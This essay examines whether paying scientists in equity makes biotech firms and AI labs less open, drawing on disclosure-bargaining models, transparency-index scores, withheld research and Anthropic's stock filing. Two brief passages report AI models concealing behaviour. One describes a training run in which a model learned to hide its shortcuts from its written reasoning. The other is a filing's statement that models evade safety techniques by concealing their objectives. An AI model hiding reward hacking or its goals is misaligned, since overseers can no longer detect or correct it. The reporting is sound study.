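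The founders had therefore settled the publishing policy before scientists like Goeddel cared much about equity, so the first few years are a poor test of whether equity erodes openness. Lasky's account of the later years is better evidence. In *Vaccine and Adhesion Molecule Research at Genentech*, an oral history, Lasky (2005) recalls that options mattered to the scientists as much as publications did, and that his own made him millions of dollars. (He adds that a salary would have satisfied him if nobody had received options, but that the scientists were annoyed that managers got more.) He published in leading journals throughout. His research on how cells stick to blood vessel walls produced papers in *Nature* and the *Journal of Cell Biology*, and a patent so broad that he expected it to earn Genentech hundreds of millions of dollars from other companies' drugs.

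So scientists with valuable options can publish a lot, and equity doesn't always lead to secrecy. But we can't tell whether Lasky would have published more, or sooner, if Genentech had paid him the same amount in cash. The millions he built up over twenty years are also small compared with what many early employees of the AI labs hold.

### Bargaining over disclosure

Gans, Murray and Stern (2013), in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, offer an explanation of why a profit-seeking company would allow papers at all. In their model, a scientist and a company negotiate before a project starts. They agree on her wage (w), on whether to patent the result (i is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't), and on how much to publish (d, which runs from nothing to everything). Their payoffs are:

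- scientist: w + (b + δB)d
- company: Π − k − w − F(i, d)Δ + δiτ

The scientist gets a wage and, if she publishes, recognition. Some recognition comes at once (b), and more comes later if other scientists cite the work (B). She discounts the later recognition (δ) because she has to wait for it. The company earns a profit of Π, minus the cost of the research (k) and her wage. If competitors use what they learn, which happens with probability F, the company loses Δ in profit. If the company has a patent, it can later charge the next group of researchers a licence fee (τ).

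Gans and colleagues assume that the firm and the scientist have equal bargaining power. As long as the wage stays above zero, the two sides do best by choosing the patent and publication terms that maximize their combined payoff and using the wage to divide it. A scientist who gains recognition from publishing therefore accepts lower pay.

Suppose, as an invented example, that competition would cost the company $4 million and that publishing is worth $500,000 to the scientist. The example leaves out research costs and licence fees.

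| Outcome | Chance of competition | Expected loss | Value of publishing | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 20% | $0.8 million | none | −$0.8 million |
| Paper only | 50% | $2.0 million | $0.5 million | −$1.5 million |
| Patent only | 10% | $0.4 million | none | −$0.4 million |
| Patent and paper | 15% | $0.6 million | $0.5 million | −$0.1 million |

The company and the scientist choose to patent and publish. Compared with patenting alone, this lowers the scientist's wage by $350,000 but gives her recognition worth $500,000. The company loses another $200,000 to competition but saves $350,000 on her wage, so each side ends up $150,000 better off. Without patents, they would choose secrecy, because publishing would cost the company $1.2 million and be worth only $500,000 to her.

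In the full model, the company and its scientist are likely to keep a discovery secret when a patent would help competitors more than it would block them, and when the scientist values publishing less than it would cost the company. If a patent would give real protection but she still cares little about publishing, they patent the discovery and publish nothing. If she values recognition highly and a patent would add little, they publish without one. They do both only if she wants to publish and the patent is worth having. Doing both is especially attractive when the paper and the patent would reveal much the same thing, because the paper then gives competitors little extra information. Gans and colleagues cite a finding that 54% of biotechnology papers by industry authors had a matching patent, compared with 30% in nanotechnology.

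However, a company that earns its money from licensing has a reason to patent a method and keep its scientists from publishing it, because a detailed paper lets later researchers learn the method without paying for a licence. Patents and papers complement each other only if the protection against competitors is worth more than the lost fees.

The same industry can also settle into either openness or secrecy with the same technology and laws. Scientists publish partly to be cited by later scientists, who can cite them only if they publish too. If scientists expect the next generation not to publish, they have less reason to publish themselves, so secrecy persists.

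### Where shares enter the bargain

Gans and colleagues note in a footnote that the company could pay the scientist in equity without changing their results. This is because the two sides would still compare the full $1.2 million cost of an unprotected paper with the $500,000 that publishing is worth to her, even though shares change who bears that cost.

The footnote holds only if the scientist and the company agree on disclosure in advance and the company can enforce the agreement. Suppose instead that there is no patent and the scientist alone decides what to say at a conference. If she earns only a salary, she bears none of the $1.2 million cost, so she talks. If she owns 1% of the company, she still talks, even though it costs her $12,000. She would have to own about 42% before she made more money by staying silent. For an ordinary employee, the contract is a much stronger reason for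 secrecy than the shares are, unless owning shares makes her more loyal than these figures imply.

Equity might affect openness more through company policy than through researchers hiding results to protect their stakes. In an extension of the model, Gans and colleagues consider a company that wants its scientist to work faster but can't write a contract that rewards her for it. The company can motivate her only by letting her publish, which gives her a reason to finish early and collect the credit. It may then allow papers it would otherwise forbid, and is more likely to do so when racing another firm. But stock options also reward a researcher when her company wins a race, so a firm that grants a lot of them may have less need for publication as an incentive and may allow less of it.

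Gans and colleagues do not explore that possibility, and nobody seems to have tested it. The effect is probably small in a company of several thousand people, where one person's extra effort barely moves the share price. A cash bonus for finishing first would have the same effect, though a young company may not have the cash.

### What scientists give up in order to publish

The model depends on scientists being willing to accept lower pay in exchange for being able to publish. Scott Stern, one of its three authors, produced the best-known evidence for this in 2004. Comparing salaries across scientists is misleading because the best ones get both more money and more freedom. Stern instead collected job offers made to postdoctoral biologists, many of whom had several, and compared each person's offers with one another. The jobs that offered more scientific freedom paid less. This remained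 true when he excluded university jobs, but the result depended critically on comparing offers to the same person. Because the finding concerns wages, it leaves open whether shares work differently.

Later work found that many scientists would not accept lower pay in order to publish. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering doctoral candidates who were about to enter the job market. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money. But of those most likely to go into industrial research, over a third would give it up for no extra pay. People who wanted recognition from their peers or hoped to contribute to society wanted more money to give up publishing, while those who cared more about money would do it for less.

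In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at firms with different publishing rules. Some seemed to regard publishing as a burden. A company can therefore keep its results secret quite cheaply by hiring people who don't mind secrecy, but it will tend to get less able scientists, because the ablest care more about publishing. The job offers were hypothetical, and people may respond differently to real ones.

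Industry also attracts people who mind limits on publishing less. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that doctoral students who preferred industry to academia were less attached to academic values and cared more about salary. So the average scientist's desire to publish is a poor guide to how hard a company's staff will push for the right to do so.

This suggests that a rich enough employer can pay people not to publish, even if they would rather publish. Cash would work as well as stock. Equity matters if it lets a company promise far more than it could pay in salaries, which is how the AI labs have used it.

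### What companies get from papers

Drug firms publish more than generosity to their employees alone would explain. Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson studied 20 large firms, which, according to Nelson, published 68,186 papers between 1980 and 1994, or about 227 a year each. Cockburn and Henderson argued that a drug company can't make good use of outside science just by reading journals. Its scientists also have to do research that academics respect and co-author papers with them, and rewarding publication encourages both. Economists sometimes call papers a "ticket of admission" to the scientific community.

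Gans and colleagues doubt that companies benefit much from letting their scientists publish. If they did, the argument goes, they would pay more to scientists who publish, and Stern found that they pay less. But a company can benefit from papers and still pay less for a job that scientists prefer, just as an employer in a pleasant city can pay less.

Papers also helped biotech firms raise money. Nelson cites research showing that investors look favourably on publications, which makes sense when a firm is years away from having a product. Later, a drug company has to persuade doctors as well as regulators, and a paper in a good medical journal helps persuade the doctors. Publishing also helped with recruitment. In an oral history that Nelson quotes, Ron Cape, a co-founder of Cetus, said his firm told recruits that earlier hires had gone back to equally prestigious university jobs after a few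 years. They could do that only because they had kept publishing.

The most sought-after academics were in a particularly strong position. Lynne Zucker, Michael Darby and their co-authors studied "star" scientists, those who had discovered the most genetic sequences, and found that biotech firms were founded where and when these stars were publishing. Articles the stars wrote with companies drew more citations than their other articles. Some stars were founders with large stakes, so ownership evidently did not stop them from publishing important work. But companies presumably sought out the stars for their most promising projects, which would have attracted citations anyway.

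Andrew Toole and Dirk Czarnitzki, who also worked on the German survey of publication bans, studied a broader group and got a less encouraging result. After American life scientists started or joined companies, their academic output fell relative to that of similar colleagues. Toole and Czarnitzki attribute the drop to the time that company work took up. Fewer papers for that reason means the public learns less, but the scientists aren't withholding results, and a demanding job that paid only cash would have the same effect. The two findings are compatible, since a scientist can write fewer papers while the ones she writes with a company are unusually good.

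### When the patents change

If companies can publish because patents protect their discoveries, they should publish less when patents weaken. Gans and colleagues point to Human Genome Sciences, an American company that searched for useful genes. From its founding in 1993 until the end of the decade, it published over 200 papers, including 52 in 1999. In 2000 and 2001, political statements and stricter patent rules cast doubt on the value of gene patents. From 2001 to 2004, the company published fewer than 40 papers a year.

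It also filed more patents, over 100 a year compared with 77 in 1999. Gans and colleagues think the company was still patenting but no longer trusted its patents to protect what a paper would reveal. They may be right, but a company moving from finding genes to developing drugs might have published less anyway. Equity is unlikely to be the cause. Biotech share prices fell heavily after 2000, so if valuable stock had been discouraging the scientists from publishing, they should have published more after the fall.

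IBM, by contrast, began encouraging its researchers to patent in 1989, and their publication rate fell during the 1990s. The economists who documented this did not claim that the push to patent caused the decline. But IBM was also coming to rely more on licence fees, and in the model, patents crowd out papers when a firm depends on such fees. Strong patents seem to help openness most at companies that earn their money by selling products, as Merck does. Merck's scientists published over 10,000 papers between 1985 and 1997, while those at the chipmaker Intel published 665, although differences in size and type of research must explain part of that gap.

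### AI without the patents

AI labs protect their training methods mainly by secrecy. Firms can patent software, and Gans and colleagues describe Microsoft researchers who patented an image-processing method and published a paper on it in the same year. But a patent on a training method is hard to enforce. Anyone can buy a rival's drug and analyse it, whereas a training method leaves little trace in the finished model, and the evidence of copying is in the rival's data centre.

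Competitors can also move much faster in AI than in biotech. Genentech waited nine years for its first approved product, and a rival that read its papers would also have faced years of development and trials. An AI lab can use a published training method within months. In the invented example, this speed would raise the chance of competition well above 50%, with billions of dollars at stake instead of $4 million. No plausible amount of professional recognition could make up for the expected loss.

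Digital audio is a closer parallel to frontier AI than biotech is, because patents mattered less in that field. Manfred Schroeder, an engineer at Bell Labs, told an interviewer that he had published parts of the technique behind MP3 files without patenting them. When he saw everyone manufacturing the result, he asked the company's patent attorney whether he had made a mistake. An engineer at a consumer technology firm told Nelson that his employer had at first published everything, then became more closed, then opened up again because it feared looking as if it had fallen behind. So companies can have reasons to publish even without patents, but their openness is less stable.

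The leading AI labs no longer need papers to impress investors as a young biotech firm did, since investors can try the models and look at the revenue, though a new lab with no product still might. Like early biotech firms, the labs employ scientists who are scarce enough to make demands. But in Gans and colleagues' model, bargaining power mostly affects pay. If a paper would reduce the company's profits by more than it is worth to the researcher, she doesn't get to publish even if she is in a strong position. Instead, she gets a larger share of what the company gains by keeping the method secret. As more labs stop publishing, there are also fewer papers to cite hers, which makes publishing worth less to her.

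On this reasoning, AI labs would keep their most valuable training methods secret even if they paid everyone in cash. They would still have good reason to publish work that wins their researchers recognition but helps competitors little, such as a test for dangerous model behaviour or a method they have already replaced.

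## What AI labs have stopped publishing, and why

For the most part, AI labs hide how they train their best models and continue to publish work that rivals can't use. But some labs have reportedly also withheld findings that wouldn't have helped any competitor, and in those cases it is harder to rule out employees' equity as a cause.

A lab can become less open in one respect and more open in another, so this section treats five kinds of disclosure separately: training methods, finished models, safety tests, unwelcome findings, and results that labs produce with their models.

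### Three editions of a transparency index

The broadest measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can build many products on. For each company's main model, the researchers check 100 possible disclosures, such as how much computing the training took, and award a point for each adequate one. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two people scored every item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest the results.

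| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |

The drop in the average score from 58 to 41 overstates how much disclosure fell. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made several of the others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, and those four averaged under 22. Without them, the average is 49, a fall of 9 points instead of 17.

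The method changed too. In 2023 the researchers looked for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to write their own reports, and companies revealed new information on about 17 items each, which explains much of that year's rise. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report in 2025, down from 74%. The researchers compiled the missing reports, including Anthropic's, and these scored about half as high on average as the companies' own. Anthropic's 46 may therefore be too low compared with the other three.

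Cases where a company stopped disclosing a particular fact are better evidence than the averages. Meta described which behaviours it permitted and prohibited in Llama 2, but didn't for Llama 4, and it published no technical report on the later model. OpenAI told the researchers in 2024 that it trained on Microsoft's cloud, but wouldn't name a provider in 2025, although its partnership with Microsoft was publicly known.

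### Training methods

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and listed the sources of its training text. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size and design, the hardware, the amount of computing, the data and the training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason, and that safety would become an important reason as models grew more capable of harm.

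Secrecy about training is now normal at the leading labs. In the 2025 index, OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing the data, computing and other ingredients of training.

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. But in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google's AI lab, DeepMind, had tightened its vetting of papers. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies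 to preserve its teams' ability to contribute.

Counts of papers suggest that the retreat began earlier. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) finds that output from five large AI companies fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at DeepMind. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that, at five AI conferences, the share of empirical papers with an industry author has dropped since peaking between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the share of papers funded by industry peaked at just over 11% in 2020 and has declined slightly since. A falling share is weaker evidence than a falling count, because it could simply mean that universities are publishing more.

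The industry papers that still appear at those conferences document their methods better than they used to, but this may only reflect which papers are left. The conference study suggests that these papers may be essentially academic research. If companies stopped submitting papers they could only partly explain, the average paper would become more open even though the public learned less.

### Model weights

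Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model, modify it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back.

In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months because it worried that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. From GPT-3 onwards it sold access to its main models instead of releasing their weights, though in 2025 it also released weights for some lesser ones. Google likewise offers small open models alongside its closed Gemini line. Anthropic has kept Claude's weights private from the start. Meta was the only one of these four companies with an open flagship model in the 2025 index.

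Outsiders learn less about a company from its released model weights than one might expect. Researchers can examine an open model without learning what data it was trained on or what problems turned up in testing. Wan and colleagues name Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta as arguably the most prominent developers of open models, but the three average just 30 points for transparency, well below Anthropic, whose model is closed.

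### Safety tests

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training details but published a system card the same day. A system card is a document that describes a model's risks, the tests for them and the safeguards against them. OpenAI and Anthropic now regularly publish system cards with their releases. Labs have therefore disclosed more about safety and less about training, though not to the same extent at every lab. The table shows the share of available points each lab earned in 2025.

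| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it acquired training data | 8% | 25% | 33% | 33% |
| Computing used in training | 0% | 0% | 11% | 22% |
| Basic facts about the model | 0% | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Risks and risk tests | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% |

Meta scored well on its model's design, which anyone with the weights can inspect anyway, and badly on safety. OpenAI's scores were nearly the opposite. Only four of the 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and reported the results at the time: OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM and the Israeli firm AI21 Labs. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. According to a Fortune headline from April 2025, one AI governance expert called the report "meager".

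Published test results are of limited use if outsiders can't repeat the tests. Only IBM released enough code and detail for outsiders to reproduce its risk tests, and no company did so for its safeguards. Readers of a system card therefore mostly have to trust the lab, a situation Merton's norms were supposed to prevent.

### Findings that embarrass the company

The most troubling accounts are of labs doing research and then preferring not to publish it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a report in WIRED that OpenAI had grown "more guarded" about releasing negative findings from its economic research team, such as data on the jobs that AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over this, including Tom Cunningham, who moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangers.

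OpenAI had similar disputes earlier. Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for advanced AI, left in October 2024 after problems over what he could publish. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI disbanded his team and put its economists under a new chief economist. A year before he left, chief executive Sam Altman had rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, over a paper Altman thought was critical of OpenAI.

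Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI brings in university economists part-time to lead their own work. It also supports outside research on AI's economic effects. Outside economists with reputations to protect are harder to silence than employees. But if the company supplies the data, it can still influence which questions they can answer.

Researchers at DeepMind told the Financial Times that the lab had held back work that made Google's models look bad. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the lab also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Someone who cared only about Google's share price would presumably have wanted that research published. Perhaps managers feared that OpenAI would respond by publishing research on weaknesses in Google's models.

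It is very difficult for outsiders to tell how common such decisions are. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that a company can suppress unfavorable results without falsifying anything, by publishing only the favorable ones. It gives Meta as an example, citing papers on how Facebook's features help people to grieve, live longer and vote. Those findings may all be correct, but a reader would need Meta's internal records to know whether it also left less flattering ones unpublished.

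Labs do sometimes voluntarily publish embarrassing information. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. This taught the model to hide its shortcuts. It openly discussed 61% fewer of them, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anthropic has published on its website an account of three real-world incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

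These disclosures are evidence that labs don't suppress everything unflattering. But Google risked fairly little with its admission, because it had found the mistake itself and the admission supported its policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning. Publishing evidence that a popular product is putting people out of work would be much riskier for a lab.

### Results produced with models

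Labs now share more of the discoveries their models make. DeepMind set an early example with AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. According to Sherwood News, more than two million researchers in 190 countries use it. Meta released hundreds of millions of predicted protein structures in 2022. Anthropic has published analyses of how people use Claude, based on a million conversations, and Wan and colleagues consider the company a leader in that kind of disclosure.

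OpenAI made the largest release so far in October 2026, when it posted 722 mathematics manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch, they solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check. This allowed mathematicians to verify and build on much of the work.

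The proofs didn't reveal how OpenAI had trained the model, which it had not released. A proof advertises the model that produced it but gives rivals little help in building a similar one. An OpenAI researcher with a large equity stake therefore has the same financial reason to publish a spectacular theorem as to hide the method behind it.

### Competition, misuse, security and lawsuits

The companies mostly cite competition. For 27 of the 100 items in the 2025 index, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantages. Google argued that the amount of computing, combined with facts about the model's design and data, could help competitors reconstruct its approach.

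This fits the bargaining model of disclosure for firms that can't rely on patents, and so does the pattern across companies. IBM, which scored 95 on the index, disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build. A rival would gain little by copying it. IBM also sells to businesses, which want to know what they are buying. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses average 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers.

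Fear of misuse could justify withholding the weights of a model that might help someone attack a power grid, but it doesn't explain why a lab would conceal its electricity consumption or the cost of a training run. The GPT-4 report cites both safety and competition as reasons for its omissions without saying which reason applies to which omission, so readers can't tell how much was withheld for safety.

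Security overlaps with misuse but concerns theft and sabotage. Google told the index researchers, plausibly, that publishing details of its training data could help people poison it, meaning plant material that corrupts the model. Yet Google and Anthropic both described how they guard their weights against theft, one of the more sensitive subjects on the list, and Wan and colleagues think companies can disclose this with little or no harm to security. General appeals to security therefore deserve some scepticism.

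Legal risk is a strong explanation for labs' silence about training data. Authors and publishers have sued several developers over copyright, and Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. A company that lists its sources may give future plaintiffs evidence. Publishing a risk test can also create legal risk, because someone later harmed by the model could use the test to argue that the company knew of the danger. Wan and colleagues suggest this is one reason companies reveal more about what their models can do than about the models' risks. European law now requires a public summary of training data, so labs may disclose more about it regardless of how they pay their staff.

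None of these explanations fits the reported trouble at OpenAI's economics team very well. A study of job losses doesn't give competitors a technique to copy or criminals a weapon. The more likely worry is that it would alarm politicians, customers and the public. That would lower the value of employees' shares, but it would also hurt the company, which would have reason to avoid bad publicity even if its staff owned no shares. Altman, for example, complained about Toner's paper even though, by his own account, he held no direct stake in OpenAI.

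### Comparisons that could implicate equity

No study isolates the effect of pay on what AI labs publish. Nobody seems to have compared researchers paid in equity with researchers paid the equivalent in cash, or tracked what the same researchers published before and after a tender offer. The best available substitute is to check whether secrecy varies with the size of employees' equity stakes, over time and between companies.

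The timing gives little support to the idea that equity led labs to publish less. The biggest step towards secrecy came in March 2023, when OpenAI stopped describing its training methods. Investors then valued the company at roughly $29 billion, which was enough to make early employees rich but about 6% of the $500 billion valuation at which staff sold shares in October 2025. Industry's share of conference papers peaked even earlier. Anthropic's score in the index rose by ten points between 2023 and 2025, while its employees' holdings became far more valuable.

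Timing alone can't show whether equity or competition led labs to publish less. Equity could have influenced staff at OpenAI in 2023 if people respond to the wealth they expect as well as the wealth they have, since staff may well have foreseen the boom. But they could equally have foreseen the competition, which was growing at the same time.

Comparing labs by how easily staff can sell their shares is a little more informative. If fear of losing money on shares they can't easily sell makes staff secretive, Google and Meta, which are publicly traded, should be more open than OpenAI and Anthropic were as private companies. But in 2025 Google and Meta averaged 36 points, while OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 40.5. On risks and safeguards, where worried shareholders would have the most to hide, OpenAI and Anthropic each earned seven of the ten available points, Google three and Meta one.

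In a broader comparison, however, Wan and colleagues report a higher average score for established technology firms, which they describe as publicly traded, than for start-ups (46.4 against 35.6). IBM accounts for the whole of this lead, as the other four listed firms average 34. The 46.4 figure matches the five listed firms only if xAI, which the text includes among the established firms, is counted as a start-up. The published scores then give the eight start-ups an average of 37.1 rather than 35.6.

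With so few companies, either comparison could easily be a coincidence. Both also measure what companies disclose, which individual researchers rarely decide. Still, the comparisons make it hard to argue that illiquid stock is the main cause of secrecy, because DeepMind tightened its publication rules even though its staff were paid in shares they could sell on any trading day.

The Chinese company Alibaba has long given its employees stock, and it releases the weights of its Qwen models, so employee ownership does not always lead a company to keep its models closed. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and a popular free model can bring it customers. Releasing weights is also a quick way for a company trying to catch up with American rivals to win over developers who might not trust, or be able to buy, a closed Chinese service. Staff who own shares in such a company therefore have a financial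 reason to favour releasing the weights.

Alibaba is open roughly to the extent that openness serves its commercial interests. It scored 26 in the index, with no points for disclosing risks or safeguards. DeepSeek, which belongs to a Chinese hedge fund, scored 32, and the two companies got the same result on 88 of the 100 items. Neither reveals much about testing, even though both give away their models, the product that American labs guard most closely.

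The French start-up Mistral shows how fast a strategy can change. Its score in the index fell from 55 in 2024, when it entered an open-weight model, to 18 in 2025, when it entered a closed one. Nothing suggests that it changed how it paid employees between the two entries. Equity seems to give employees an interest in the company's strategy, whether that is to publish or to withhold.

Equity-heavy pay could still affect secrecy indirectly, by making researchers more willing to accept it. Scientists at early biotech firms won the right to publish partly because they wanted it badly and could work elsewhere. At DeepMind, according to Nolan, the stricter rules caused friction with researchers who had joined to do open-ended science, and some left. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, none of which is known for letting people publish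 its training methods. Current and former staff told Nolan that the attractions included cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft and shares in OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of a listing. Large pay packages, in cash as well as stock, apparently made up for whatever freedom these people gave up.

Money may also not explain every gap in what researchers study. Strauss and colleagues looked for papers on risky uses of AI after its release, in areas such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. These uses were the subject of only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of papers from six leading American universities, where few authors can own much stock in a frontier lab. The companies' share is slightly lower even though they have data on real use that academics lack, but most of the neglect must have a cause other than money.

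### What a stock market listing forces out

American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose what an investor would need to know. Anthropic's listing therefore revealed information it had been free to keep private, including how much equity its staff held. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141 billion and had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. In the index a year earlier, Anthropic had earned none of the nine points for disclosing the computing behind its model. Readers still can't tell from the new figures what went into a particular version of Claude.

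The public did not see this information until the filing was released on 26 October 2026, less than a month before trading began. Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft to the regulator on 1 June.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of warnings to investors in a filing of roughly 300. Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that its models perform a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine that work. The models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, so Anthropic said its ability to measure their alignment might decline. This admission is significant because Anthropic's system cards depend on such measurements.

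The length of a company's risk warnings doesn't show which risks its managers worry about most. Companies list every danger they can think of because shareholders can sue over one that was left out. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the risk sections of several technology companies' listing documents. Anthropic's runs to 69,800 words and Meta's to 15,600, but the quantum computing firm Quantinuum's runs to 50,400, even though quantum computers aren't expected to threaten human survival.

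Critics found the filing too mild. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, and that it played down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, a much stronger warning than the filing's "could". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the document has little on dangers to everyone else, and proposes a second kind of prospectus for the public. The filing has so little on these dangers because the law is meant to inform investors.

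Being publicly listed does not make a company open about its technical work either. Google and Meta have published audited accounts for many years, but they still scored 41 and 31 in the index. Securities law requires a listed company to tell investors about its finances, who controls it and its legal troubles, but lets it keep its training methods secret.

A listing might make a lab more guarded, since any awkward finding can move a share price that employees watch daily. After two weeks of trading, it is too early to tell whether that has happened at Anthropic. If the filing did understate the danger, staff wealth is one possible motive, but Anthropic was also trying to sell stock to the public, and would have had that reason to sound reassuring even if it had paid every employee in cash.

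## How owning shares affects judgements of risk

Someone who owns shares in an AI lab might see a danger clearly and accept it, because she would share in the gains while other people would bear much of the harm. Or she might look at the same ambiguous test result as everyone else and sincerely conclude that there is little to worry about. Penalties can deter her in the first case but do little in the second, because she thinks she is being careful.

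### What an option does to a gamble

An option holder can gain more from a rise in the share price than she can lose from a fall, because she doesn't have to exercise the option. If the share price is below the exercise price, she gets nothing, whether the shares have fallen by a little or a lot. This protects her less when the share price starts far above the exercise price, because she then has more to lose.

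Suppose two Anthropic employees hold share options when the share price is $83, the company's offer price. The exercise price is $2.91 for an early hire, the average for the company's staff, and $83 for a newcomer. The company could release a model before finishing its safety tests. Suppose this has an even chance of going well and adding $20 to the share price, and an even chance of leading to an accident that takes off $60. To keep the sums simple, assume both employees have to use their options as soon as the result is known.

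| | Finish the tests ($83) | Release goes well ($103) | Accident ($23) | Average if released | Effect of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One share | $83.00 | $103.00 | $23.00 | $63.00 | −$20 |
| Option at $2.91 | $80.09 | $100.09 | $20.09 | $60.09 | −$20 |
| Option at $83 | $0 | $20.00 | $0 | $10.00 | +$10 |

Releasing early is a very bad bet for the company. The early hire loses as much on average as any shareholder, because her option behaves like a share unless the price falls by more than 96%. The newcomer gains on average. In reality, the newcomer would have years to use her option, so it would be worth a good deal even at $83, and an accident would destroy much of that value. She therefore has less reason to gamble than the table suggests, but still more than a shareholder does.

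Most options at Anthropic began like the newcomer's but are now like the early hire's. The incentive to gamble is therefore strongest just after a grant, fades as the company succeeds, and returns if the share price falls back towards the exercise price. Restricted shares don't create this incentive.

Early staff who hold shares have a reason to be more cautious than colleagues who hold cash. Economists often assume that people care about percentage changes in their wealth, so losing half hurts more than gaining half helps. On that assumption, someone with $10 million in company shares and $500,000 elsewhere would pay about $1.3 million to avoid an even chance of the share price rising or falling by half, while a colleague with $10.5 million in the bank would pay nothing.

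### Accidents that cost more than the company

This strengthens the argument that owning shares gives staff a selfish reason to prevent accidents. But it applies only to accidents whose costs the company would bear, and even then shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth.

At the offer price, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth $1.11 trillion. Suppose that releasing a model early would add $20 billion to that, but carry a 1% chance of an accident that does $5 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $50 billion. Even if courts gave the whole company to the victims, the shareholders' expected loss would be only about $11 billion, against an expected gain of $19.8 billion. On average, they would gain nearly $9 billion from a decision that leaves the world about $30 billion worse off.

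An employee on a fixed salary would not share in the gain as a shareholder would, though she might still want to please her managers. The most extreme accident would kill everyone, including the employee. That gives her a strong reason to be careful, but the reason is the same whether she is paid in salary or shares.

### Chief executives and product recalls

The best direct evidence on options and safety comes from companies that make food, medicines and medical devices. Wowak (2015), in *CEO stock option pay may increase product safety problems*, summarises a study conducted with two colleagues. They followed 386 chief executives from 2004 to 2011, all at listed companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For each executive, they measured the proportion of pay that came as options over two years, valued when granted, and then examined product recalls in the following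 year.

One study found that companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in options were more likely to have a recall and had more recalls. Morgenson (2015), in *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*, reports that the study covered both products that could kill or seriously injure people and products whose effects were temporary or treatable. According to the blog post *Stock options* (2016), raising options from 25% to 75% of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35%. This is presumably a relative increase, so a company with a 10% chance of a recall would have a 13.5% chance after the change. That is a modest effect for such a large change in pay.

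Unlike most of the evidence on commercial ties, Wowak's study concerns equity itself, and it compares chief executives who are paid in different ways. But their pay other than options could include restricted stock as well as cash, and the study did not examine restricted stock. A board that wants a bold strategy may also hire a bold chief executive and grant a lot of options, in which case the options themselves may have had no effect. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, since a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would keep selling.

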